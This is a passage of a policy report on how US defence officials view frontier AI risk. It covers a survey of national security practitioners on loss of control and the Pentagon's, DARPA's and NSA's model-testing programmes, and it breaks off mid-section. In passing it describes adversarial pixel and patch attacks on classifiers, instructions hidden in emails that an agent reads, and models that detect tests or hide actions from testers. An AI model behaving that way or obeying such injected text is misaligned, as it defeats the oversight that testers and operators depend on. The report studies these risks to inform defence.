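Two days after Michael spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Cameron Stanley, who leads the CDAO, rejected the idea on 23 September. "While there are risks with any technology," he said, "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that he spoke hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, so he may have partly wanted to avoid conceding anything before the talks.

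Stanley also praised the department's relationship with the frontier laboratories and said he wanted to harness their commercial dominance. He said that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil and that more than two million used the platform in a single week, as Graham (2026) also reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the United States' most important tasks, for military and economic reasons. He called it a race the country cannot lose, according to a summary of the interview in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation. He thought the department could be very effective at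 assessing such risks but had so far avoided the responsibility.

### How strong is the case against slowing down?

Sherman, Stanley and others in the administration argue that China will not stop, that delay leads to deaths, and that people will remain in command of military AI.

The claim about China has good support. In their annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, the US intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aims to overtake the United States by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Michael told the Senate that the American lead was six to twelve months. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, puts it at two to three months. If American companies stopped for six months while Chinese companies continued at their present pace, much or all of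 the lead could disappear.

This is a good argument against a pause that only the US observes, but many advocates want an agreement with China instead. Senator Bernie Sanders, who on the day Stanley spoke introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, has called on Trump and Xi to negotiate such an agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said in the paper that Beijing will not engage on nuclear arms control but appears more interested in arms control for AI.

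Nobody yet knows how such an agreement would work, and a training run would probably be harder for inspectors to detect than a missile silo. Medeiros also thinks China is interested because it knows it is behind. Stanley could fairly reply that the American lead makes China willing to talk.

Michael's testimony about copying complicates the claim that China would pull ahead during an American pause. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, a pause would leave them with fewer new models to copy. They could still catch up through their own research, but overtaking would be harder. His testimony also suggests that better protection against copying would preserve some of the American lead without anyone developing AI faster.

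"Disarmament" is also a misleading word for a pause in training new models, because the military would keep every model it already uses. Armed forces take years to absorb AI, as The Cipher Brief's article on military adoption argues, so the Pentagon would still have existing models to adopt during a pause. Hacking is the clearest exception, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful as soon as someone runs it. That makes the former official's comparison stronger than Stanley's, since without Mythos the NSA would lose a tool it was already testing.

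The claim that delay leads to deaths is true of some systems. In March Michael asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). Better AI might also spare civilians. In 2021 Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, cited an analysis which found that misidentification led to about half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan. But neither purpose obviously requires a more capable general-purpose model. The laser needs a good drone detector, which engineers could build during a pause in frontier AI development.

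Haste can also put lives at risk. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying parts for nuclear weapons and nearly led US forces to board it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the department. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, said an analyst seemed to have used a chatbot not designed for targeting. The details are second-hand, but such errors become more likely when millions of staff get a new tool before learning its weaknesses.

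The promise that people will remain in command is the weakest part of the case. Népszava reported that Trump has said advanced AI will stay under human control. But Michael has described a case where a person could contribute very little. In his example, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to tell by eye what the interceptor is aiming at. He considers autonomy low-risk here because the interception happens in space.

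That judgement is reasonable, but it depends on limiting the damage an error could do, because nobody has time to catch the error. An interceptor performs one task and can cause little harm elsewhere, while an agent with access to military networks has many more ways to cause harm, as the Hugging Face attack suggests. Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be steerable, and testers would need to determine whether such agents meet that standard.

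### Denying a risk and leaving it to others

None of these officials said that frontier AI is harmless. Hegseth judged one risk smaller than another, and Stanley acknowledged risks without saying what should be done about them. Michael came closest when he mocked fears of extinction, but he has also said that misuse is a real danger and that companies have a duty to prevent it. Better evidence of danger might change the mind of an official who doubts the risk, but an official who thinks companies should handle it would also need evidence that they cannot. The Hugging Face attack was some evidence of that, yet two months later Michael still left much of the job to the market and the industry.

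There are decent reasons to give companies this responsibility. They build the models, employ most of the people who understand them and can change them before release. The Pentagon has no general power to regulate private companies, and its proper role may be the testing that the NSA now does. Blumenthal's complaint is therefore too broad on hacking.

Companies have a commercial reason to hurry, because a developer that spends three more months on safety tests may lose customers to a faster rival. If the rival's model then helps someone attack a hospital, much of the harm falls on outsiders. The January strategy adds to this pressure, because the Pentagon is a large customer and now favours suppliers that can deliver their newest models quickly. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a discussion whose participants saw advantages in relying on private firms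 for a potentially existential capability, but worried that the strategy did too little to direct work on defence-specific needs.

The department also asks companies for safeguards against other users while rejecting limits on its own lawful use. These positions are consistent if the law and military command restrain the Pentagon well enough. But they can conflict, because a model that refuses to help a criminal write an attack program may also refuse to help an NSA operator. A company can build a separate version for the government, but someone then has to ensure that the less restricted model does not leak or misbehave.

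Public remarks are an imperfect guide to what officials believe. Sherman, Hegseth, Michael, Stanley and Meink all spoke as civilian officials of an administration with a policy to defend, and Trump has described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy". An official who feared losing control of advanced AI would have had good reason not to say so at a conference.

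## What do officers and defence officials themselves believe about the risks?

Officials may speak more frankly in a confidential survey than in public. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published one in September 2026 that asked 111 people with national security experience more than 70 questions (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Most respondents saw a real chance that people will lose control of AI within ten years. The survey is a much weaker guide to the views of serving officers, because nobody outside IST knows how many took part.

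### Who answered

IST recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in an interview. IST designed the questionnaire to take 30 to 50 minutes and offered $150 for finishing it. Everyone answered questions on general risks, warfare and policy. People with relevant expertise could also complete sections on cybersecurity (42 did), nuclear weapons (42) and chemical and biological weapons (25).

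About 97 of the 111 people sampled were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired lieutenant generals. Of these, 47% (about 45 people) had served in the Department of Defense at some point. They made up about 41% of the whole sample, although DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, put the share at nearly half. The share from the wider defence establishment may be higher, because IST counted the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency under the intelligence community.

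IST has not published how many respondents are currently serving. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bridget Williams, who worked on the survey, as saying that it reached "many people" now serving in the US government. She gave no number, and she was referring to the whole government rather than the Pentagon. The published results also don't separate people with defence experience from the diplomats, White House staff and academics who responded. Every figure below therefore describes a mixed group, a large minority of whom had worked for the department.

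### Losing control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of those who answered put it at 10% or more. But respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%.

The Institute for Security and Technology misstated this result in its publicity. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), states that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, but 33% was the probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. According to Mauro, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili told the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although a person who gives it a 33% chance thinks AI is twice as likely to stay under control.

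Some of the spread in the answers may also come from respondents interpreting "outside human control" differently. The press release describes a scenario with no way to regain control, while the published chart refers only to AI operating outside human control. An agent that escapes for a weekend before engineers shut it down would fit the chart's wording but not the press release's.

Respondents thought mass death was much less likely than a loss of control. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Most of the remaining 60% chose a figure between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who gives a 33% chance to a loss of control and 3% to a catastrophe must think that at most one in eleven losses of control would kill more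 than 10 million people.

Most respondents are closer on extinction to Emil Michael, who dismissed such fears as a "doom loop", than to the engineer he was answering. They also seem less alarmed than AI researchers. In a 2023 academic survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The comparison is rough because the researchers' question had no 50-year limit.

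In another survey, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). These results look more alarming mainly because of the survey's definitions. It counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a severe enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

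### How soon, and with how much warning

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median forecast for systems that significantly surpass humans in every domain was 2038, though twenty respondents thought such systems would never exist. A few objected to the questions. One wrote that AGI was not a useful idea for making policy, and others suspected companies of distorting the definition to attract investment.

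If the median guess is right, the government has about six years to prepare. Among respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system and 39% were sceptical. Several commented that nobody has a process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. On this view, a general who learned that a model had started to hide its actions from testers would have no agreed threshold for withdrawing it and perhaps no one to report the problem to.

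The cybersecurity specialists were also unsure whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said it depends entirely on how people build and deploy the system.

### The 61% figure

The survey's best-known result compares the risk of catastrophe that respondents expect with the risk they would accept. IST asked what probability of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. If a respondent puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% but would accept at most 5%, the country is taking too much risk by that person's own standard.

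Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them (45%) expected more risk than they would accept, and 9 (16%) put both figures in the same range. The remaining 22 (39%) expected less. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 61% judged the risk to be at or above their own limit.

The answers from the 9 people in the middle are ambiguous because respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers. Someone who picked "1% to under 5%" twice might expect 2% and accept 4%. Without these 9, the people clearly above their limit are a minority of the 56. The survey's foreword refers to "a majority of respondents", but 34 people are 31% of the 111. Many of the others declined to set a limit, including 24% who said they were too uncertain to name one. Even if IST had drawn the 56 at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would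 be about 48% to 72%.

The 61% is also easy to misread as a measure of alarm, because it depends on how much risk respondents would accept as well as how much they expect. A respondent who expects a 2% risk and would accept less than 1% is over their limit, while one who expects 15% and would accept 20% is under theirs, despite expecting far more danger. The sample may well include both, since 35% of respondents set their limit below 1% and 12% set it at 20% or higher.

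### Speed, safety and red lines

The group as a whole was divided on how to balance speed of development against safety, though people who think the risk is too high might be expected to favour slowing down. Of the group, 38% wanted a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% did the same for speed. The foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution, but the gap between the safety and speed camps is about three people.

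A respondent can consistently believe that the risk is unacceptable and agree with the Pentagon's leaders that American restraint would not reduce it, because China would carry on. IST did not ask respondents to explain their choice, so this reading is a guess. It fits with another result, in which 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, which would also bind rivals, and only 10% were opposed. Some of the rest doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

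Respondents disagreed less about the kind of AI to build. Only 10% would prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. The others mostly preferred systems limited in purpose, autonomy or both. Frontier companies are working hard on the combination that respondents liked least, and the department wants agents based on those companies' models for planning campaigns.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked which limits respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

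| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI does not autonomously start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
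| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The near-unanimity on nuclear weapons is reassuring but not very informative, because the limit matches declared US policy. The 56% who would forbid lethal autonomy without human authorisation may want stricter rules than Directive 3000.09, depending on whether they would count a commander's decision to launch a radar-hunting drone as authorisation for each attack.

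The limit on cyber operations goes further beyond current policy, since the directive exempts cyber capabilities altogether. But 73% of respondents also named cyber defence as one of the military's most significant opportunities for AI. A defensive agent may have to block an intruder before a human operator can respond, which a literal ban would forbid. Respondents probably meant the limit to apply to attacks. These figures show where respondents feel uneasy, but a rule the Pentagon could apply would need much more exact wording.

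### Can the government check what it buys?

When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited comments on the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, a group of respondents pointed to testing. They said it had been underfunded for years and that there was no independent process for evaluating models. One feared that decision-makers could not verify how AI systems behave before using them for critical military functions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of the survey's key findings was that the government has to take AI companies' claims about their models on trust.

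Others connected the problem to a shortage of technical staff. If nobody in an office can tell whether a supplier's safety claim is true, officials have to ask the supplier, or one of its competitors. One respondent warned that companies could use this dependence to shape policy in favour of profit. The dependence also affects who leads the debate, because officials who rely on a company for technical facts will find it hard to contradict that company about risk.

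IST gave no percentage for these views, so it is unclear how widespread they are. The researchers used large language models to help find themes in the written answers, then read the full text. Some answers may also predate the June 2026 executive order that gave the NSA its role in benchmarking frontier models. However, answers to the closed questions are consistent with these views. About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, more than for any other measure, so without independent testing the government would have less of the safeguard they trust most.

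### Unreliable tools and frontier risk

Much of the worry in the survey is about tools that make mistakes or that people use badly. The top military concern, which 62% ranked among their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions until commanders could no longer keep up. Even a system that worked as designed might leave a general approving strikes without time to think. The nuclear specialists worried most about mistaken or ambiguous recommendations from AI and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily; 62% of them ranked each among their top three. Several respondents doubted that anyone could ever trust a language model in a nuclear crisis, because officers would have no time to check its output.

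The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton found similar concerns elsewhere in government in April 2026, when it polled 105 federal officials who make decisions about IT and cybersecurity, though not specifically in defence. Only 28% were highly confident that they could field AI agents securely, while 58% said their agencies had already deployed or were piloting them, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*. At 22% of the organisations, nobody had settled who is accountable when an agent causes a security incident. The officials worried mainly about leaks of sensitive data, unauthorised actions and manipulation by attackers. An agent that takes unauthorised actions could be an early case of lost control, but the poll did not cover catastrophic risks.

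The IST respondents' main concern about frontier AI was misuse. When asked for the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Of the 25 specialists in chemical and biological weapons, 70% thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of bioweapons development or would within three years. They disagreed about how much it matters that a model can design a pathogen, since an attacker still has to grow, store and spread it.

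Among the leading threats, the closest to loss of control was people gradually ceding agency to AI, which 39% of respondents put in their top three. Yet 87% gave at least a 10% chance to AI operating outside human control. The two results are compatible, because a person can think an event fairly likely without ranking it above a biological attack, but they show how much the apparent level of concern depends on the question. Official policy's focus on misuse, especially hacking, matches what these respondents ranked first.

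### How far to trust the survey

The survey's main weakness is its sample. Some 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to complete a 40-minute questionnaire about it. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the views of a brigade commander who has never had a reason to think about AGI. The foreword suggests that the number of respondents guarded against bias, but a larger sample from the same networks could be just as skewed.

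The survey's sponsor had an interest in the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a partner from the start, organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Institute for Security and Technology's launch announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), listed "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the topics months before IST began writing the questions. Asking several questions about catastrophe may lead respondents to take it more seriously than they otherwise would. IST also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

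But some of the results did not suit the sponsor, which suggests that it did not steer the answers heavily. Only 12% of respondents strongly prioritised safety over speed, and most put the probability of extinction below 1%. They rated international coordination, which a negotiated pause would require, as the least effective of the measures against catastrophic risk. IST states in its policy that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation, advised on the questionnaire.

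Former officials can also speak more freely than serving ones, whose careers depend on leaders who have strongly and publicly committed to speed. Confidentiality reduces this difference but doesn't remove it, especially for people who answered in an interview. Former officials may also be out of date, and some serving ones know classified test results that would raise or lower their estimates. IST could partly resolve this by publishing the two groups' answers separately, if the groups are large enough to protect people's identities.

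The survey's exact percentages should not be applied to the Pentagon's workforce, but it does show that dozens of people with long careers in national security consider a loss of control a serious possibility. The concern therefore extends beyond AI companies and campaigners. The respondents may not have reached this view independently, since people who work on AI policy read the same research and attend the same meetings as everyone else in the debate. They also answered before the Hugging Face attack became public. Tkeshelashvili thinks the summer's incidents would have influenced the results, most likely by increasing concern.

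### Former officials who speak in public

Some former officials criticise the department under their own names. In March 2026 a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's vice-president for policy was one of the signatories. The dispute was about mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the letter is evidence of worry about how the military uses AI, but it is little evidence of whether the signatories fear that frontier models will escape control.

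Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, addresses both concerns in the IST survey's foreword, which he wrote with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They write that the first military AI projects showed that algorithms fail when the data is poor, when testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. They add that the government still lacks the independent capacity to test AI systems, years after the Pentagon first tried to build it.

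On frontier AI, Shanahan and Reiner argue that the experts closest to the technology cannot agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. They conclude that AI companies face more uncertainty than the companies have admitted in public. Shanahan's warning about testing carries particular weight because it comes from experience fielding these systems. The claim about loss of control relies more on the survey and shares its limitations.

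In the foreword, both men want the government and the companies to build enough testing capacity to settle the disagreement, instead of putting those resources into a faster race, but neither calls for a pause. Their recommendation extends the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI, in which a system has to be proven before troops rely on it, to models that might resist testing.

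## What safety research and testing does the defence establishment do itself?

The defence establishment already has some of the testing capacity that Shanahan and Reiner want the government to build, but uses most of it on other problems. DARPA funds research to make military AI harder to deceive and easier to predict, and the CDAO has had medical staff look for faults in chatbots. The NSA helps measure what malicious users could do with frontier models, but its assigned role covers only hacking. Little of the published work concerns models that might act against their operators' intentions.

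### DARPA's work on deception

In 2019 DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on inputs crafted to fool a model. An image classifier uses a picture's pixels to score each possible label, such as "lorry" or "tank", and picks the label with the highest score. An attacker who works out which pixels affect the scores most can alter them slightly so that the classifier picks a different label, though a person would see no difference in the picture. Researchers have also fooled models in the physical world with printed patterns. An army might hide a tank from a drone's software by fixing such a pattern to the turret.

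GARD's contractors included IBM, Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2021 the researchers released free tools, including a testbed called Armory, which runs many attacks against a proposed defence under the same conditions, and a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places. The testbed was useful because many published defences had worked only until someone designed an attack specifically for them. DARPA passed GARD's tools to the CDAO in 2024, as the programme was ending. The tools let the military measure the weakness better, but nobody has yet found a defence that stops every attack of this kind.

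Researchers have mostly demonstrated these attacks in laboratories, where, as DARPA points out, they control the data and can inspect the AI's inner workings. An enemy will usually have neither advantage, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the danger, though they may also understate it because an enemy can combine several methods. Nobody was known to be checking deployed military AI for such weaknesses in operational conditions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*.

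DARPA sought bids in spring 2025 for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to fill that gap. The programme will set up a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. *HR001125S0009 SABER*, the call for proposals, asks for tools the team can use against battlefield systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team may also attack the equipment around a model, for instance by tampering with the computer it runs on.

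DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that SABER's exercises will not include large language models, because the programme concerns discriminative AI, which sorts or labels its inputs. This focus is defensible, since the military already relies on such systems to find targets, but it leaves out the chatbots on GenAI.mil and the agents that the department wants to use to plan campaigns. DARPA does not appear to have published SABER's total budget or any results.

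### DARPA's search for guarantees

Language models do fall within Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which DARPA (2024) announced that May. The programme starts from the premise, stated in its solicitation, that methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and cannot do "do not currently exist". Testers usually give a model a set of problems, count the correct answers and hope that the score carries over to real use. *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote abstract by Shafto, the programme's manager, describes evaluation as "almost exclusively empirical", with essentially no way to predict how a model will perform once deployed.

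AIQ tests whether mathematics can predict a model's performance better than test scores alone. For example, a model might add columns of ten numbers correctly in 99% of trials, but that score alone does not show how well it would add columns of fifty. A theorem about how the model processes long inputs might establish a minimum accuracy, and experiments could then check whether the model meets it. In the programme, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists develop the theory while other teams test it on models at scale, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*.

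DARPA made an award to the research institute SRI International on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The software company Kitware received $3.7 million to lead test and evaluation and build an evaluation toolkit, according to its announcement, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The programme's total cost does not appear to be public. After a year of work, Shafto promised to highlight "promising avenues", which suggests that usable guarantees for large models are still some way off.

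AIQ may be the most valuable of these programmes for addressing frontier risk, though this is not its main purpose. A reliable way to prove that a model cannot design a working cyberattack would give more assurance than any number of failed attempts to make it do so. But AIQ studies capabilities, and the risk of losing control of a model also depends on how it tends to use them.

A newer DARPA programme, CLARA, aims to build AI systems designed from the start to be easier to check. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives its conclusions by explicit logical steps. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, the reason is that machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which has slowed its use in critical military tasks.

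### The CDAO's tests of language models

The CDAO has run narrower tests of whether language models are good enough for a particular job. In a pilot reported in January 2025, the office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked more than 200 clinicians and health analysts to look for faults in three models. The participants had the models summarise clinical notes and act as a medical advice chatbot, and reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

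The result shows that people who know a job can find many faults that a general benchmark might miss. It doesn't show how often those faults would occur in a clinic, because the participants were trying to find them. The exercise also had little bearing on frontier risk.

In 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI to design a framework for testing language models, including questions that developers would not see beforehand, because a model trained on them could score well by recalling the answers. With this contract, the department turned to the AI industry for test methods as well as models. The CDAO seems to have published much less about how it tests the models on GenAI.mil than about this framework.

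### Why 3,000 trials may not be enough

Suppose the department wants to show that an AI agent which orders supplies sends a delivery to the wrong place less than once in every 1,000 orders. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers who want 95% confidence need that chance to fall below 5%:

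0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough. If the agent fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. The main difficulty is that the calculation depends on assumptions that suit an image classifier better than a general-purpose agent. The number of trials is less of a problem, because computers can run thousands of simulated orders at once.

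The trials have to be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 trials. But if an agent that mishandles a scenario does so in every wording, only 100 of those trials are independent. Passing all of them would then rule out only failure rates above about 3%, thirty times the target.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. For a classifier that looks for tanks, testers can list most of the conditions that matter, such as terrain, weather and camouflage. The conditions an agent might meet are harder to list. A supply officer might give it access to a new database, or an enemy might hide instructions in an email that it reads. If the trials included neither, they provide little evidence about how the agent would respond. The supplier may also release a new model, which the CDAO would aim to deploy within 30 days, and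 3,000 trials of the old version do not establish the new one's failure rate.

Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Sayash Kapoor, an expert on evaluating agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). If the supply agent took 50 steps per order, a person or program would have to examine 150,000 steps.

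If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, trials cannot show how it will behave in use. Researchers have found that frontier models can often tell tests from real use, and more trials of the same kind would not solve this problem. Testers would do better to check the limits around the agent, such as whether it can reach a network it isn't authorised to use, because those limits should hold however the model behaves.

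### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA's main unit for this subject is the AI Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced in September 2023. Its best-known public work is guidance, including *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which it published in April 2024 with American and allied agencies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises organisations to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), limit access, and test a system again after changes. Guidance from May 2025 covers data that an attacker has corrupted to change what a model learns.

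Congress gave the Center a basis in law in the fiscal 2025 NDAA and a more specific job in the fiscal 2026 act. Section 6601 of the later act directs it to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Such guidance is mainly a defence against misuse by thieves, but it might also help a little against loss of control. A laboratory that stops large files from leaving its network makes it harder for a spy to steal a model's weights and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. But a spy has to break in, while an AI agent may already have permission to write code and run programs on the laboratory's computers. Guidance designed to keep intruders out could leave those permissions unchanged.

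NSPM-11 broadened the Center's work with companies. It directs the Center and other parts of the government to help industry secure its data centres and advanced models. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include joint testing and research. That wording allows experiments on how models evade their operators, but does not require them.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks the NSA to test

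Under Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, a developer that shares a covered frontier model gives access to "the Federal Government". The order does not name the agency that will examine the model or list what the examiners should look for. The NSA's director applies a classified benchmark, but the Treasury and CISA share the job of building it. Press reports often present the NSA as the government's tester of unreleased models, which is more definite than the order's text.

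In a typical test of cyber capability, evaluators give a model software with a known flaw and count how often it produces a working attack. The NSA has not disclosed its tests, so outsiders do not know how hard they are or whether they measure a model acting alone or helping a skilled hacker.

The order attaches no ban or penalty to the label. To give defenders a head start, the developer and the government pick "trusted partners", which might include a bank or a power company, to receive the model before its wider release. These partners can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA's advice, coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs.

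Giving partners early access to a model is a sensible defence against hacking, because a bank can repair its software before criminals get the same model. It would do much less against other dangers. A hospital cannot install a patch against a new pathogen, and early access does not stop a model from hiding its actions from its developer. The choice to measure only cyber capability therefore also steers the remedy towards protection against hacking.

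In May 2026 administration officials discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), but the final order gives it no such role. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days with a model rather than the final 30. Trump postponed the signing in late May, fearing that parts of the order would hurt the United States in its race with China. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly objected to him in person.

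### What has happened since the order

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials met companies on 4 August but planned to share the details only with those taking part. The framework is not classified, but it was still unpublished on 10 September.

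On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta cautions that "access" could equally mean an ordinary subscription or a look at an unreleased system, and that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that companies had begun to submit models.

Better evidence came in late September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official telling Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, some part of the government was testing models regularly by then. But the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the reports do not reveal whether the NSA did the testing or what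 it found.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That is a serious gap, because nobody can recall such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards. The NSA can test one after its release, but by then potential attackers have it too. But the administration also wants other countries to adopt American open models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A secret review before release might discourage companies from publishing them.

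The scheme is also not purely voluntary in practice, because the administration has other powers over developers. It required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute. Companies that have seen this happen may well prefer to cooperate.

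Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy has a purpose, because a published benchmark would help adversaries learn which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. The NSA could release the number of models it had assessed, and the number it had designated, without revealing any test questions. Until it does, Congress and the public can't tell how active the programme is.

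### Work with CAISI

Defence bodies also work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In November 2024, under its earlier name, the centre set up a task force on national security risks whose members included the NSA, the CDAO and the Department of Energy. CAISI brings its agreements with the developers, and the security agencies bring their knowledge of which hacking methods or weapons designs would be dangerous. CAISI's tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so they are broader than the benchmark in Trump's order.

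Before the executive order, the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order gave the central decision to the NSA's director and left NIST, CAISI's parent agency, with a consulting role.

CAISI has since become less visible. In June Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that it had received orders to stop publishing its test results (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November, the Associated Press found, the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others argue that closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence.

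The loss of published results also makes the Pentagon harder to judge. Outsiders could compare CAISI's reports with the companies' own claims about their models, and a classified benchmark cannot replace those reports. Emil Michael has meanwhile joined the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which may have given the department more influence over frontier AI policy.

### How much of the work concerns frontier risk

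The known work falls into four groups according to the problem it mainly addresses:

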